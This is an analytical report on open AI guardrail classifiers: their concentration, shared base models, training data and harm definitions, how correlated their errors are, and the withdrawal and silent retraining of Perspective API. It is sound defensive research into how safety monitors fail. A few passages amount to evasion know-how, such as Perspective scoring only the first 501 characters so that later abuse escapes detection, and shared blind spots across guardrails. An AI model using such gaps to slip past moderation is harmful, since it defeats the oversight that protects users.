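The download counts for the two most popular models are hard to take at face value. In January 2025, *llama*, a list of Meta's models by the Hugging Face user 5OUNDWAVE5, showed 9,030 downloads for Prompt Guard. By September 2026 the figure was nearly 500 times higher, even though Meta had released a successor and advised developers in *Llama Prompt Guard 2* to switch to it. Applicants for the old model also need Meta's approval, so it is unlikely that millions of people downloaded it in a month. More likely, some widely used software downloads the old version each time it starts.

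Longpre and colleagues describe a clear case of automated downloads. Each time the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, test a change to their code, the tests automatically download a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A guardrail with 0.6 billion parameters is convenient for such tests because it downloads quickly and needs little memory. It is also the default in a Mozilla.ai software library, according to the library's page *Qwen3Guard*, so developers who never compared the sizes may be using it. This doesn't prove that most of the 1.33 million downloads were automated, because small models are also popular for good reasons. Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six competing developers combined.

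Other kinds of use barely show up in download counts. A company can download a guardrail once, copy it to a hundred servers and check millions of messages a day, and Hugging Face may record a single download. Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3 for its customers, and their calls add nothing to Meta's count. OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure service have no downloads because neither company releases the models. OpenAI's service is free, so it is plausible that most small developers use a hosted service. If they do, download counts cover only a minority of them.

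Data on general language models suggests how large the difference between downloads and use can be. Lambert and Brand compared downloads with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many hosted models. Qwen led by far in downloads, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter with 31.1 per cent of the text processed in January 2026, ahead of Xiaomi with 27.2 per cent. The OpenRouter shares imply an HHI between 0.17 and 0.28, equivalent to four to six equal-sized suppliers, against about two by downloads. The OpenRouter data is also biased, because it covered only the ten most-used open models each month and, as Longpre and colleagues point out, OpenRouter's customers are not typical.

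Download counts for the original models also miss copies published under other names. GaleneAI's *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B Content Safety* is a compressed version of the older NVIDIA guardrail in the table. A copy of its page stored in February 2026 showed 4,012 downloads in a month, two and a half times as many as NVIDIA's own page showed in April. NVIDIA's page offers an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer must combine with Meta's Llama 3.1. GaleneAI had already combined them, which may explain why its version was downloaded more. Crediting those downloads to NVIDIA would more than triple the guardrail's apparent use.

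Some developers do not use Hugging Face. As of May 2026, Ollama, a program for running models locally, listed 864,400 downloads of Google's ShieldGemma, apparently a running total. Spread over two years, that would be about 36,000 a month, roughly twice the monthly count for NVIDIA's Gemma-based guardrail. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists 8,200 downloads of OpenAI's smaller guardrail. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports nearly 36,000 Hugging Face downloads for three versions of Granite Guardian but gives no time period.

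Including the missing publishers would make the supply look less concentrated. If Google and IBM each had 36,000 downloads a month, a high estimate for IBM, the HHI without the smallest Qwen3Guard would fall from 0.36 to 0.22, equivalent to about 4.5 equally sized suppliers. The supply is probably somewhere between having one dominant publisher and having four or five substantial ones. Even four or five is far fewer than the number of publishers a developer would find in a search.

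### Where the weights come from

Counting each guardrail once, regardless of downloads, gives a more stable measure of concentration, because download shares can change within months while a released model's origins are fixed. With one current guardrail each from Meta, Google, Alibaba, IBM, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Ai2, the HHI by publisher is 0.143. Five of the seven trained their own base models. Ai2 built WildGuard on a model from Mistral AI, and NVIDIA builds its guardrails on models from Meta or Google. Counting by maker of the base model therefore groups NVIDIA's guardrail with Meta's or Google's and raises the HHI to 0.184, equivalent to 5.4 equal sources. This drop from seven is much smaller than the drop in the example with six publishers.

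A longer list would show more overlap. Small publishers can rarely afford to train a base model, so including more of them would add names faster than sources. NVIDIA's Aegis is a further-trained Llama Guard, so it builds on Meta's safety training as well as Meta's general language model. Later Llama-based guardrails from NVIDIA, including the version 3 model in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), start from Meta's general model without Llama Guard's safety training.

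The guardrails grouped under "Llama" all derive from weights Meta supplied, but they can differ a great deal. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, a catalogue page for the smallest Llama Guard 3, traces that model to Llama 3.2, while the 8-billion-parameter version comes from Llama 3.1. For Llama Guard 4, Meta started from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model in which some layers each contain seventeen parallel parts called experts. One expert processes every token, and the other sixteen each process only some. Meta deleted those sixteen and trained the remaining model to classify content.

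A guardrail gets most of its language ability and general knowledge from its base model. Meta warns that Llama 4's training data may limit Llama Guard 4's common sense, command of languages and coverage of its policy. A publisher that builds on someone else's base model inherits such limits and can correct only some of them with a few tens of thousands of safety examples.

### Where the training data comes from

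Publishers share training data more widely than weights. Meta used Anthropic conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot for the first Llama Guard. NVIDIA used prompts from Anthropic's published collection for Aegis, and IBM used some for Granite Guardian. BeaverTails, a public dataset of more than 300,000 labelled questions and answers from Peking University, also derived many of its questions from Anthropic's data. Each group wrote or generated new answers and applied its own labels, so the datasets differ considerably. But several later guardrails learned from harmful requests that people thought to write around 2022, before they had seen an AI agent with access to someone's bank account.

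WildGuardMix, which Ai2 published with WildGuard, has about 92,000 examples. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, labelled most of the training portion. Any guardrail trained on that portion learns in part to reproduce OpenAI's judgement in 2024, even if its publisher and users have no relationship with OpenAI. In 2025, researchers at the National University of Singapore made GuardReasoner by adapting Llama models using parts of several public datasets: WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They used GPT-4o to write the reasoning that the guardrail learned to imitate. A developer who uses GuardReasoner therefore still relies on several large companies.

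Human labels can also come from a small group. NVIDIA employed an average of twelve annotators at a time over six months for the dataset of about 30,000 prompts and responses behind its V2 guardrail. All lived in the United States. Eight had backgrounds in creative writing and four in engineering, and NVIDIA trained them to work with language models. NVIDIA later trained its Gemma-based guardrail on about 86,000 samples with a mix of human, automated and synthetic labels. Meta reused the training data of two Llama Guard 3 models for Llama Guard 4, adding examples with several images and more text in other languages. An error in the older labels could therefore persist in a model with new weights.

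An HHI for training data would mean little. The index counts each download toward one supplier, but a guardrail can draw on five datasets at once, and publishers seldom reveal the proportions. Qwen reports 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses for Qwen3Guard, more than ten times as many as WildGuardMix contains. Google says only that it trained ShieldGemma on its own synthetic data and on public datasets. There may therefore be more overlaps than those publicly known.

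### Where the definitions of harm come from

Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 closely follow a list of hazards that MLCommons, an industry consortium, drew up for testing how safely chatbots respond. Its 13 categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, weapons of mass destruction, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and false information about elections. Meta added a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for attempts to misuse tools that run program code.

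Many cases depend on how a category is worded. In Meta's version, defamation must be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, so a lie about a dead person does not count. Suicide and self-harm includes disordered eating. The elections category covers factual errors about how, when or where to vote, but not false claims about a candidate. These choices are reasonable for a general chatbot, but a company that tests its guardrail on data built from the same list of categories will not discover what the list leaves out.

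Other publishers use different lists of risk categories. NVIDIA has 23, including profanity, manipulation and high-risk government decision making. It kept them when it switched from Meta's base model to Google's, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety*. NVIDIA's page for IBM's guardrail, *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, refers users to IBM's Risk Atlas for the risks the model can detect. ShieldGemma has only four categories: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Qwen3Guard has eight, plus a ninth for attempts to override the main model's instructions. One of the eight, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures.

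At the bookkeeping company, NVIDIA's category for unauthorised advice might flag a correct answer about deducting a van, and so might Meta's, but Qwen3Guard has no such category. A false story about a finance minister would fit Qwen's political category more easily than any of Meta's. Two guardrails can therefore disagree about a message even when both apply their own rules correctly.

Download counts also don't show reliance on ready-made policies, which developers can adopt without using the provider's model weights. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI published six teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including ones on graphic sexual content, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI says other reasoning models can use them too, so a company could run one of Alibaba's reasoning models with OpenAI's definitions of harm.

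Developers can edit the policies, so their definitions of harm to teenagers can differ from OpenAI's and from one another's. everyone.AI, one of the organisations OpenAI consulted, wrote an additional policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which covers chatbots that encourage a young person to depend on them. If most developers use the six policies unchanged, OpenAI will in effect define harm to teenagers for many small products.

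The next table brings the three kinds of ancestry together.

| Guardrail | Weights | Training data | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Scout, reduced | Llama Guard 3 data, more images and languages | MLCommons list and one addition |
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | Llama Guard | Anthropic prompts, human labels | NVIDIA's list |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 | About 30,000 items, human labels | NVIDIA's 23 categories |
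| Nemotron 3 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | Gemma 3 | About 86,000 items, mixed labels | The same 23 categories |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix, mostly labelled by GPT-4 | Ai2's list |
| GuardReasoner (Singapore) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails, ToxicChat | Mixed, from the four datasets |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 1.19 million labelled items | Qwen's nine categories |
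| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | Google's synthetic data, public datasets | Four categories |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (IBM) | Granite 3.0 | Human labels and synthetic data, some Anthropic prompts | IBM Risk Atlas |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | gpt-oss | Not itemised | The developer's policy, or OpenAI's teen policies |

### Free substitutes and common origins

The case for calling this a competitive market is fairly strong. At least eight organisations publish guardrails, most of them free, and a developer can download a replacement in an afternoon. Regulators usually worry about a high HHI because a dominant supplier can raise prices, but Alibaba cannot charge for copies of Qwen3Guard that people have already downloaded under a permanent licence. If nearly everyone uses the smallest Qwen3Guard, that may be because they like it, and they could switch if it stopped suiting them.

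Leading positions have also changed quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads only in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had almost twice as many (942.1 million against 476.0 million). On OpenRouter, Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in a year. A publisher can also change supplier. NVIDIA put a Llama-based guardrail on Hugging Face in August 2025 and released a Gemma-based one with the same categories in March 2026. Its customers could keep their rules about which categories to block, but had to accept a different model's mistakes.

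Switching models is harder than downloading them, however. Besides Llama Guard 4's category codes and Qwen3Guard's three grades, a developer may have to handle the structured records that NVIDIA's models return or ShieldGemma's "Yes" or "No". Mozilla.ai's library converts Qwen3Guard's answers to a standard form with a score from 0 to 1, and treats any answer it cannot read as a failed check. Such software standardizes the format, but Qwen's definition of an unethical act still differs from Meta's definition of hate.

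Developers with particular needs also have fewer substitutes. A company in Lyon, for example, can't use Llama Guard 4 because of its licence. A company with Arabic-speaking users has fewer good options because two of the three guardrails tested in *SalamahBench* missed most sexual content. Popularity is a poor guarantee that a publisher will maintain a guardrail, because publishers give guardrails away and earn little or nothing directly from them.

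Common ancestry also weakens the case for competition, but how much it matters depends on what goes wrong. If Meta stopped hosting Llama Guard, the bookkeeping company could move to Granite Guardian or to NVIDIA's Llama-based guardrail. NVIDIA's model descends from one of Meta's, but that would not matter as long as the weights and the licence remained available. For this kind of failure, the number of publishers is a reasonable guide to the company's options.

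If a guardrail misses a type of fraud because the early prompts left it out, or because GPT-4 consistently labelled it as harmless, switching to another guardrail trained on the same data might not help. In that case, the number of independent sources is a better measure of concentration than the number of publishers. There are fewer independent sources than publishers, but nobody can say how many fewer. Whether guardrails with common origins actually make the same mistakes is a separate question.

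A company that wants a second guardrail as a check on the first can at least avoid the overlaps that publishers disclose. Aegis and Llama Guard would be a poor pair because Aegis is a further-trained copy of Llama Guard. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard have different base models, different publishers and separately written categories. Only IBM and Alibaba could determine whether the two also learned from some of the same examples, by comparing their training data.

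## Whether shared guardrails fail together

If the bookkeeping company's copy of Llama Guard 4 misses a harmful message, every other copy with the same prompt and settings will almost certainly miss it too. It is less clear how much this matters, or whether different guardrails that share a base model or training data also miss the same messages.

### From common use to common failure

The argument that shared guardrails are dangerous has four premises. The first is that many products use the same guardrail, or guardrails with common components. The second is that common components lead to common mistakes. The third is that the same harmful items reach many of these products. The fourth is that many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread over time.

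*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is the best-known account of the risks of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every plant is the same variety. The paper shows that sharing a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. People had usually assumed that such an algorithm improves decisions in normal times but can fail everywhere when conditions change.

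In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would get a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates.

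The proof needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking.
- The firm that chooses second does better on average if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if they both kept their recruiters than if they both used that algorithm.

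This theorem has little bearing on guardrails, because two chatbots don't compete to block the same message. A later paper on a similar hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest possible loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The older concern about changing conditions is more relevant to guardrails. If a new kind of invoice fraud appears that Meta's training data did not cover, every company that relies on Llama Guard 4 may miss it at the same time.

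Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They use "outcome homogenisation" for cases in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. A shopkeeper might ask three chatbots a harmless question about painkillers and get three refusals, because all three companies use the same guardrail. The measure is

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

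Suppose two chatbots each wrongly block 5 per cent of customers. If their errors were independent, both would block the same customer 0.25 per cent of the time. If this actually happens 2 per cent of the time, *H* is 8, meaning that both chatbots block eight times as many customers as expected.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes models fail the same people. Using credit and census data, they trained some groups of models on the same examples and others on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same examples generally failed more of the same people, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

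The results for common base models were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, models built from a common base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. On text, failures overlapped most when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the base model. Training the base model's own weights further, as most guardrail publishers do, reduced the overlap. However, the models in each group did different tasks, such as detecting earrings and detecting necklaces. Two guardrails do much the same task, so their mistakes may overlap more.

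The premise that the same items reach many products holds only for some kinds of harm. A request for a forged invoice may reach hundreds of chatbots if someone posts it on a forum, while a bankrupt shopkeeper's desperate message reaches only one.

### One item and a hundred products

Suppose 100 small companies each use a guardrail that has a 0.3 chance of missing a given harmful item. On average, 30 of their products will miss it, whether they use separate guardrails or the same one. Sharing a guardrail changes how much that number varies from item to item.

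If the errors are independent, the number of products that miss a given item has a standard deviation of the square root of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 4.6, so almost every item will get past between 20 and 40 products. If all 100 companies use one model, the standard deviation is about 46, because an item gets past every product 30% of the time and none of them the rest of the time.

Sharing one guardrail is sometimes safer than using many independent ones. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon may need only one chatbot to answer. If each guardrail has a 30 per cent chance of missing the request, at least one of 100 independent guardrails will almost certainly miss it, while a single guardrail shared by all 100 chatbots has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Sharing is worse when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. A fraud team that can investigate 40 cases a week would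 rarely get more than that if the guardrails were independent, but it could get 100 at once if they were all the same.

The difference also shrinks relative to total misses as the number of unrelated items grows. For 1,000 such items, the expected total is 30,000 misses. The standard deviation is about 145 with independent guardrails and 1,450 with a shared one, which is still under 5 per cent of the total. A shared guardrail therefore matters most when one item, or many variations on it, reaches many products.

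Real guardrails probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two products' misses, *n* is the number of products and *p* is the chance of a miss, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 4.6 to about 15. Even if the companies in this example all chose different guardrails, they could still have far more bad weeks than they would if the errors were independent.

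### Two guardrails in series

A developer might run two guardrails and block anything that either one flags. A harmful item then gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for this, which simplifies when both guardrails have the same miss rate:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$$

If two guardrails each miss harmful content with probability *p* = 0.3 and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.09. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 0.216. The second guardrail therefore stops 70 per cent of what the first one misses when the errors are independent, but only 28 per cent when the correlation is 0.6.

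| Correlation between misses | Standard deviation among 100 products | Chance that two guardrails both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 46 | 0.30 |

A small advantage of correlated errors is that two guardrails used together block fewer harmless messages. If each guardrail wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, the pair would block 9.75 per cent of them with independent false alarms, but about 6.9 per cent with false alarms that have a correlation of 0.6.

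A second guardrail can catch nothing extra even when the correlation between its misses and the first one's is well below 1. Suppose the first guardrail misses 10 per cent of harmful items and the second misses 30 per cent. The correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.51, and at that level the second misses everything the first does. A developer who read 0.5 as "half independent" would therefore overestimate the benefit of adding the second guardrail.

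Independence is hard to achieve because some inputs are difficult for every system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this point to older software research. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem argues that a common base model adds to the problem, because companies with different owners, staff and budgets can still inherit the same blind spots if they fine-tune the same model. The argument is plausible, but Ghanem did not test it on guardrails.

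### Correlated errors in general language models

The largest measurements concern general language models answering exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if wrong answers were random. In the larger group, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent.

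In the larger group, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent, although neither company had announced a connection. A developer therefore cannot assume that models from different companies have separate origins.

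More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. If guardrails follow this pattern, their errors may become more similar as they improve.

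Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent has no direct equivalent for guardrails. An exam question has several wrong answers, but a safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one, so two guardrails that are both wrong about a message always agree. For guardrails, the useful question is how often they are wrong about the same messages. The measure that Goel and colleagues built on can answer it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

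Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. Two guardrails that are each 90 per cent accurate would match on 82 per cent of items by chance. If they matched on 90 per cent, the score would be 0.44, and both would be wrong on 5 per cent of items instead of the 1 per cent expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A guardrail might likewise be too lenient towards a chatbot built on the same base model. However, the models were grading factual correctness, so the finding is only a reason to test guardrails for this leniency.

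*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four general models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, on a task closer to a guardrail's. The models had to stop dangerous actions by an AI agent, such as deleting a production database. A separate layer of 174 fixed rules searched the text of each action for known patterns. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked.

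Two of the models each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent, more than either model, but only 1.3 per cent got past both the rules and one of the models. Independent errors would have given 1.4 per cent.

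Pairing a language model with the weaker rules therefore worked better than pairing it with another language model. The developers had used some of the test actions to write or correct the rules, so the rules probably did better here than they would on new material. On actions from an unfamiliar field, the rules alone missed 52.9 per cent.

Yang also estimated that between 32 and 62 per cent of the models' overlap, depending on the method, came from actions that were difficult for all of them. Switching to a different company's model might not remove that part of the overlap.

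Models can be vulnerable to the same deliberate attacks, as well as make the same ordinary mistakes. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that the average number of different attacks needed to compromise all eight of the general models they studied fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the models were trained on the outputs of a common teacher model. Several guardrails also learned from one company's model, but the study did not include any guardrails.

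### What is known about guardrails

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how strongly errors correlate among guardrails built on the same base model. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote that researchers had not yet measured this correlation for any pair of safeguards, related or not. They tested seven safeguards under attack and found no pair whose failures coincided measurably more than those of an unprotected model attacked twice. Only one of the seven was a guardrail model, so the study could not compare two guardrail models.

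The most direct remark about guardrails built from one another is in *ThinkGuard* (2025), which notes that the behaviour of NVIDIA's Aegis "closely resembles" that of Llama Guard, the model NVIDIA built it on. The paper gives examples of their outputs but doesn't count the errors that both models make, so it can't show how much protection a developer would gain by running both.

Other evidence suggests that the base model is only part of the explanation. *LongGuard* (2026) sorted 15 guardrails by how they failed on long texts. WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which have different base models, were both in the group that collapsed completely. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 and GuardReasoner both derive from Llama models but failed in different ways. The groups reflect broad patterns, so two guardrails in the same group may still miss different texts.

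Several studies report how often guardrails agree. This doesn't measure how often they make the same errors, since two perfect guardrails would always agree and have no errors in common. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. ShieldGemma's scores with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. WildGuard's verdicts also had a kappa of 0.67 with a measure of whether the answers were factually accurate, which is separate from whether they were harmful.

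The four harm classifiers in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) agreed much less, with most pairs scoring below 0.20. Two pairs reached 0.38 and 0.33 on particular test sets. The paper says common training data or similar architectures probably explain the higher scores, but it did not test this. Low agreement isn't necessarily good, because a useless classifier would also disagree with a good one.

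To measure how often guardrails make the same mistakes, researchers need the correct label for each item and every guardrail's verdict on it. Published tables usually leave out the individual verdicts. Wu and colleagues, for example, give separate error rates for 18 guardrails, but readers cannot tell from these which mistakes coincide.

In the Arabic results in *SalamahBench*, Qwen3Guard caught 40 of 45 harmful answers with sexual content, Llama Guard 4 caught 14, PolyGuard caught 4, and a majority vote of the three caught 17. These totals are possible only if all three guardrails missed the same four or five answers. If their errors were independent, about three shared misses would be expected. But Qwen3Guard missed only five answers in all, which is far too few to show whether the guardrails tend to fail together.

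Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found that weaknesses discovered in one of four image guardrails carried over to another in only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of cases. They attribute this to the guardrails' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. This is good evidence that four guardrails can have different weaknesses, but guardrails with the same encoder might share weaknesses. The four guardrails could also make the same ordinary mistakes.

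The bookkeeping company could measure how often any two guardrails miss the same harmful messages. Suppose it has the 250 labelled harmful messages it needs to estimate recall, and each guardrail misses 50 of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same messages. At the correlation implied by Yang's figures, both would miss about 27. The company could tell these cases apart by comparing the guardrails' results in a spreadsheet, without knowing what either model was built from.

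### The case for one well-maintained guardrail

A single good guardrail can be safer than two mediocre ones. If two guardrails each miss 30 per cent of harmful items and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, together they let through about 22 per cent, more than twice as much as a single guardrail that misses 10 per cent. Even if their errors were independent, the pair would let through 9 per cent, and the developer would have to run two models and accept more false alarms.

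Kim and colleagues found some support for choosing models for accuracy rather than diversity. In their simulated job market, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

One repair to a shared guardrail can also help everyone who uses it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when someone improves a widely used model or dataset, everyone who builds on it can benefit. If 100 companies use 100 separate guardrails, each may have to discover the same weakness itself, and a five-person company may never find it.

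Fast enough repair can matter more than whether failures are correlated. Suppose a harmful item reaches ten of the 100 products each day for ten days. If all the products use one guardrail and the publisher repairs it everywhere after the first day, the expected number of misses falls from 30 to 3. Separate guardrails would still average 30 misses if nobody shared what they learned.

This depends on somebody reporting the problem, the publisher fixing it and the companies receiving the fix. A host can update its service for all its customers at once, though a bad fix would reach them just as quickly. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. If only a quarter of the companies installed the fix after the first day, the expected number of misses would be about 23. Publishers of free guardrails also promise little support, so a fix might never come.

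A small developer could get some of both benefits by adding a few fixed rules of its own to one well-maintained guardrail. The bookkeeping company could show a helpline number whenever a message contained certain phrases about suicide, whether or not the guardrail flagged it. Such rules would miss messages phrased in unexpected ways, but the company could write them in an afternoon and correct them without waiting for Meta.

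## Records of classifiers withdrawn or changed

Jigsaw will close its Perspective API on 31 December 2026. Forums and publishers have used this free service to find toxic comments since 2017, and Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model behind it without telling them. The host Groq, which rented Llama Guard to developers, withdrew one version in June 2025 and its replacement nine months later. Developers who downloaded Llama Guard from Meta can still run it, though Meta does not appear to have released a new version since April 2025.

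### How Perspective became the standard tool

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective itself, mostly as a baseline for other classifiers. In another 140, they used it as a measuring tool to score text from language models (61 papers), study online discussions (50) or filter training data (29). The remaining 18 were critiques.

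The service was free, covered 18 languages and took about a tenth of a second to return a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of toxicity. Applicants needed Jigsaw's approval, and Jigsaw did not make its criteria clear. Once approved, they could ask for a larger quota. Google's backing gave the service credibility before anyone had properly validated it.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's popularity then kept people using it. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web fragments for testing language models, came with Perspective scores, and so did HELM, a widely used set of tests from Stanford. Researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones had a reason to use Perspective even if another classifier suited their work better. This explanation rests on a literature search and qualitative evidence, so it cannot show how much each reason mattered. Perspective also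 detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, although all of them did badly.

The bookkeeping company could easily choose OpenAI's moderation service for similar reasons. The service is free, comes from a famous company, and doesn't require anyone to write a policy.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Jigsaw is closing the service because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and because it wants to work on other problems. Neither reason concerns how well the service worked for its users. The service was free to them, so Jigsaw had no revenue from them that might have persuaded it to keep the service open.

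Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026. A forum that grew during the year therefore couldn't raise its limit, even though the service was still running. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that other tools exist.

### Retraining without notice

A forum might ask its moderators to read every comment that scores above 0.75. If Jigsaw retrains the model, the same comment can get a different score, so the moderators may read different comments even though the forum hasn't changed its rule.

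Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts had been scored by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49 per cent reduction, though the two counts give 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

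The drop was steeper at the top of the scale. The collection originally had 25,000 texts with scores of 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 in 2023. A forum using the rule above would have flagged about four fifths fewer texts in this collection, and its moderators might have mistaken the change for an improvement in users' behavior.

Part of the drop probably comes from how the makers chose the texts. They took a quarter of the texts from the top quarter of Perspective's scale, although such texts are rare on the web. Some of these high scores would have been mistakes by the older model, and almost any new model would score those texts lower. An ordinary forum probably lost a smaller share of its flags.

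However, scores also fell for texts that nobody had selected in this way. HELM asks each language model to continue 1,000 prompts and reports the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. HELM had kept the result from when each model was added, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models in April 2023. The results of 13 models changed, and the largest changes were mostly decreases. 24 models moved to a different rank, because a model's rank can change even when its own result does not.

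OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved furthest, from 35th to 23rd, when its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Many models had similar scores, so a small change could move one a long way. The least toxic models hardly moved. HELM had been running for only about six months. (Pozzobon and colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models held the top places both before and after.)

Datasets can also preserve a service's old scores long after the service has changed. If Harsh and colleagues used the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts in their comparison of 14 guardrails, some guardrails were marked wrong for passing texts that a later version of Perspective would also have passed.

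Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model. In its early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Slurs and coded language also change, so a model frozen in 2017 would have missed more abuse each year. Users needed notice of changes to the model and the option to stay on an older version while they tested the new one. Jigsaw had an announcement group but said it could not report every update there. Pozzobon and colleagues found that one research team's toxicity score had fallen from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication, and they found no announcement that would explain the drop.

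Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention. A user could therefore avoid detection by putting abuse after that point.

This record does not show that Perspective is worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues warn that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published descriptions of the model, the training data and its own tests for bias. Critics can find fewer faults when a company publishes less. The scores from OpenAI's service may have changed more or less often than Perspective's, but outsiders don't have comparable evidence to judge.

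### What forum operators did

Most of the research on Perspective is about researchers, so the evidence about small operators comes mainly from their own posts. ClassicPress, a publishing-software project, told its members in an undated announcement, *Perspective API*, that it had switched the service on for its forum and that the service would need some fine-tuning to avoid false positives.

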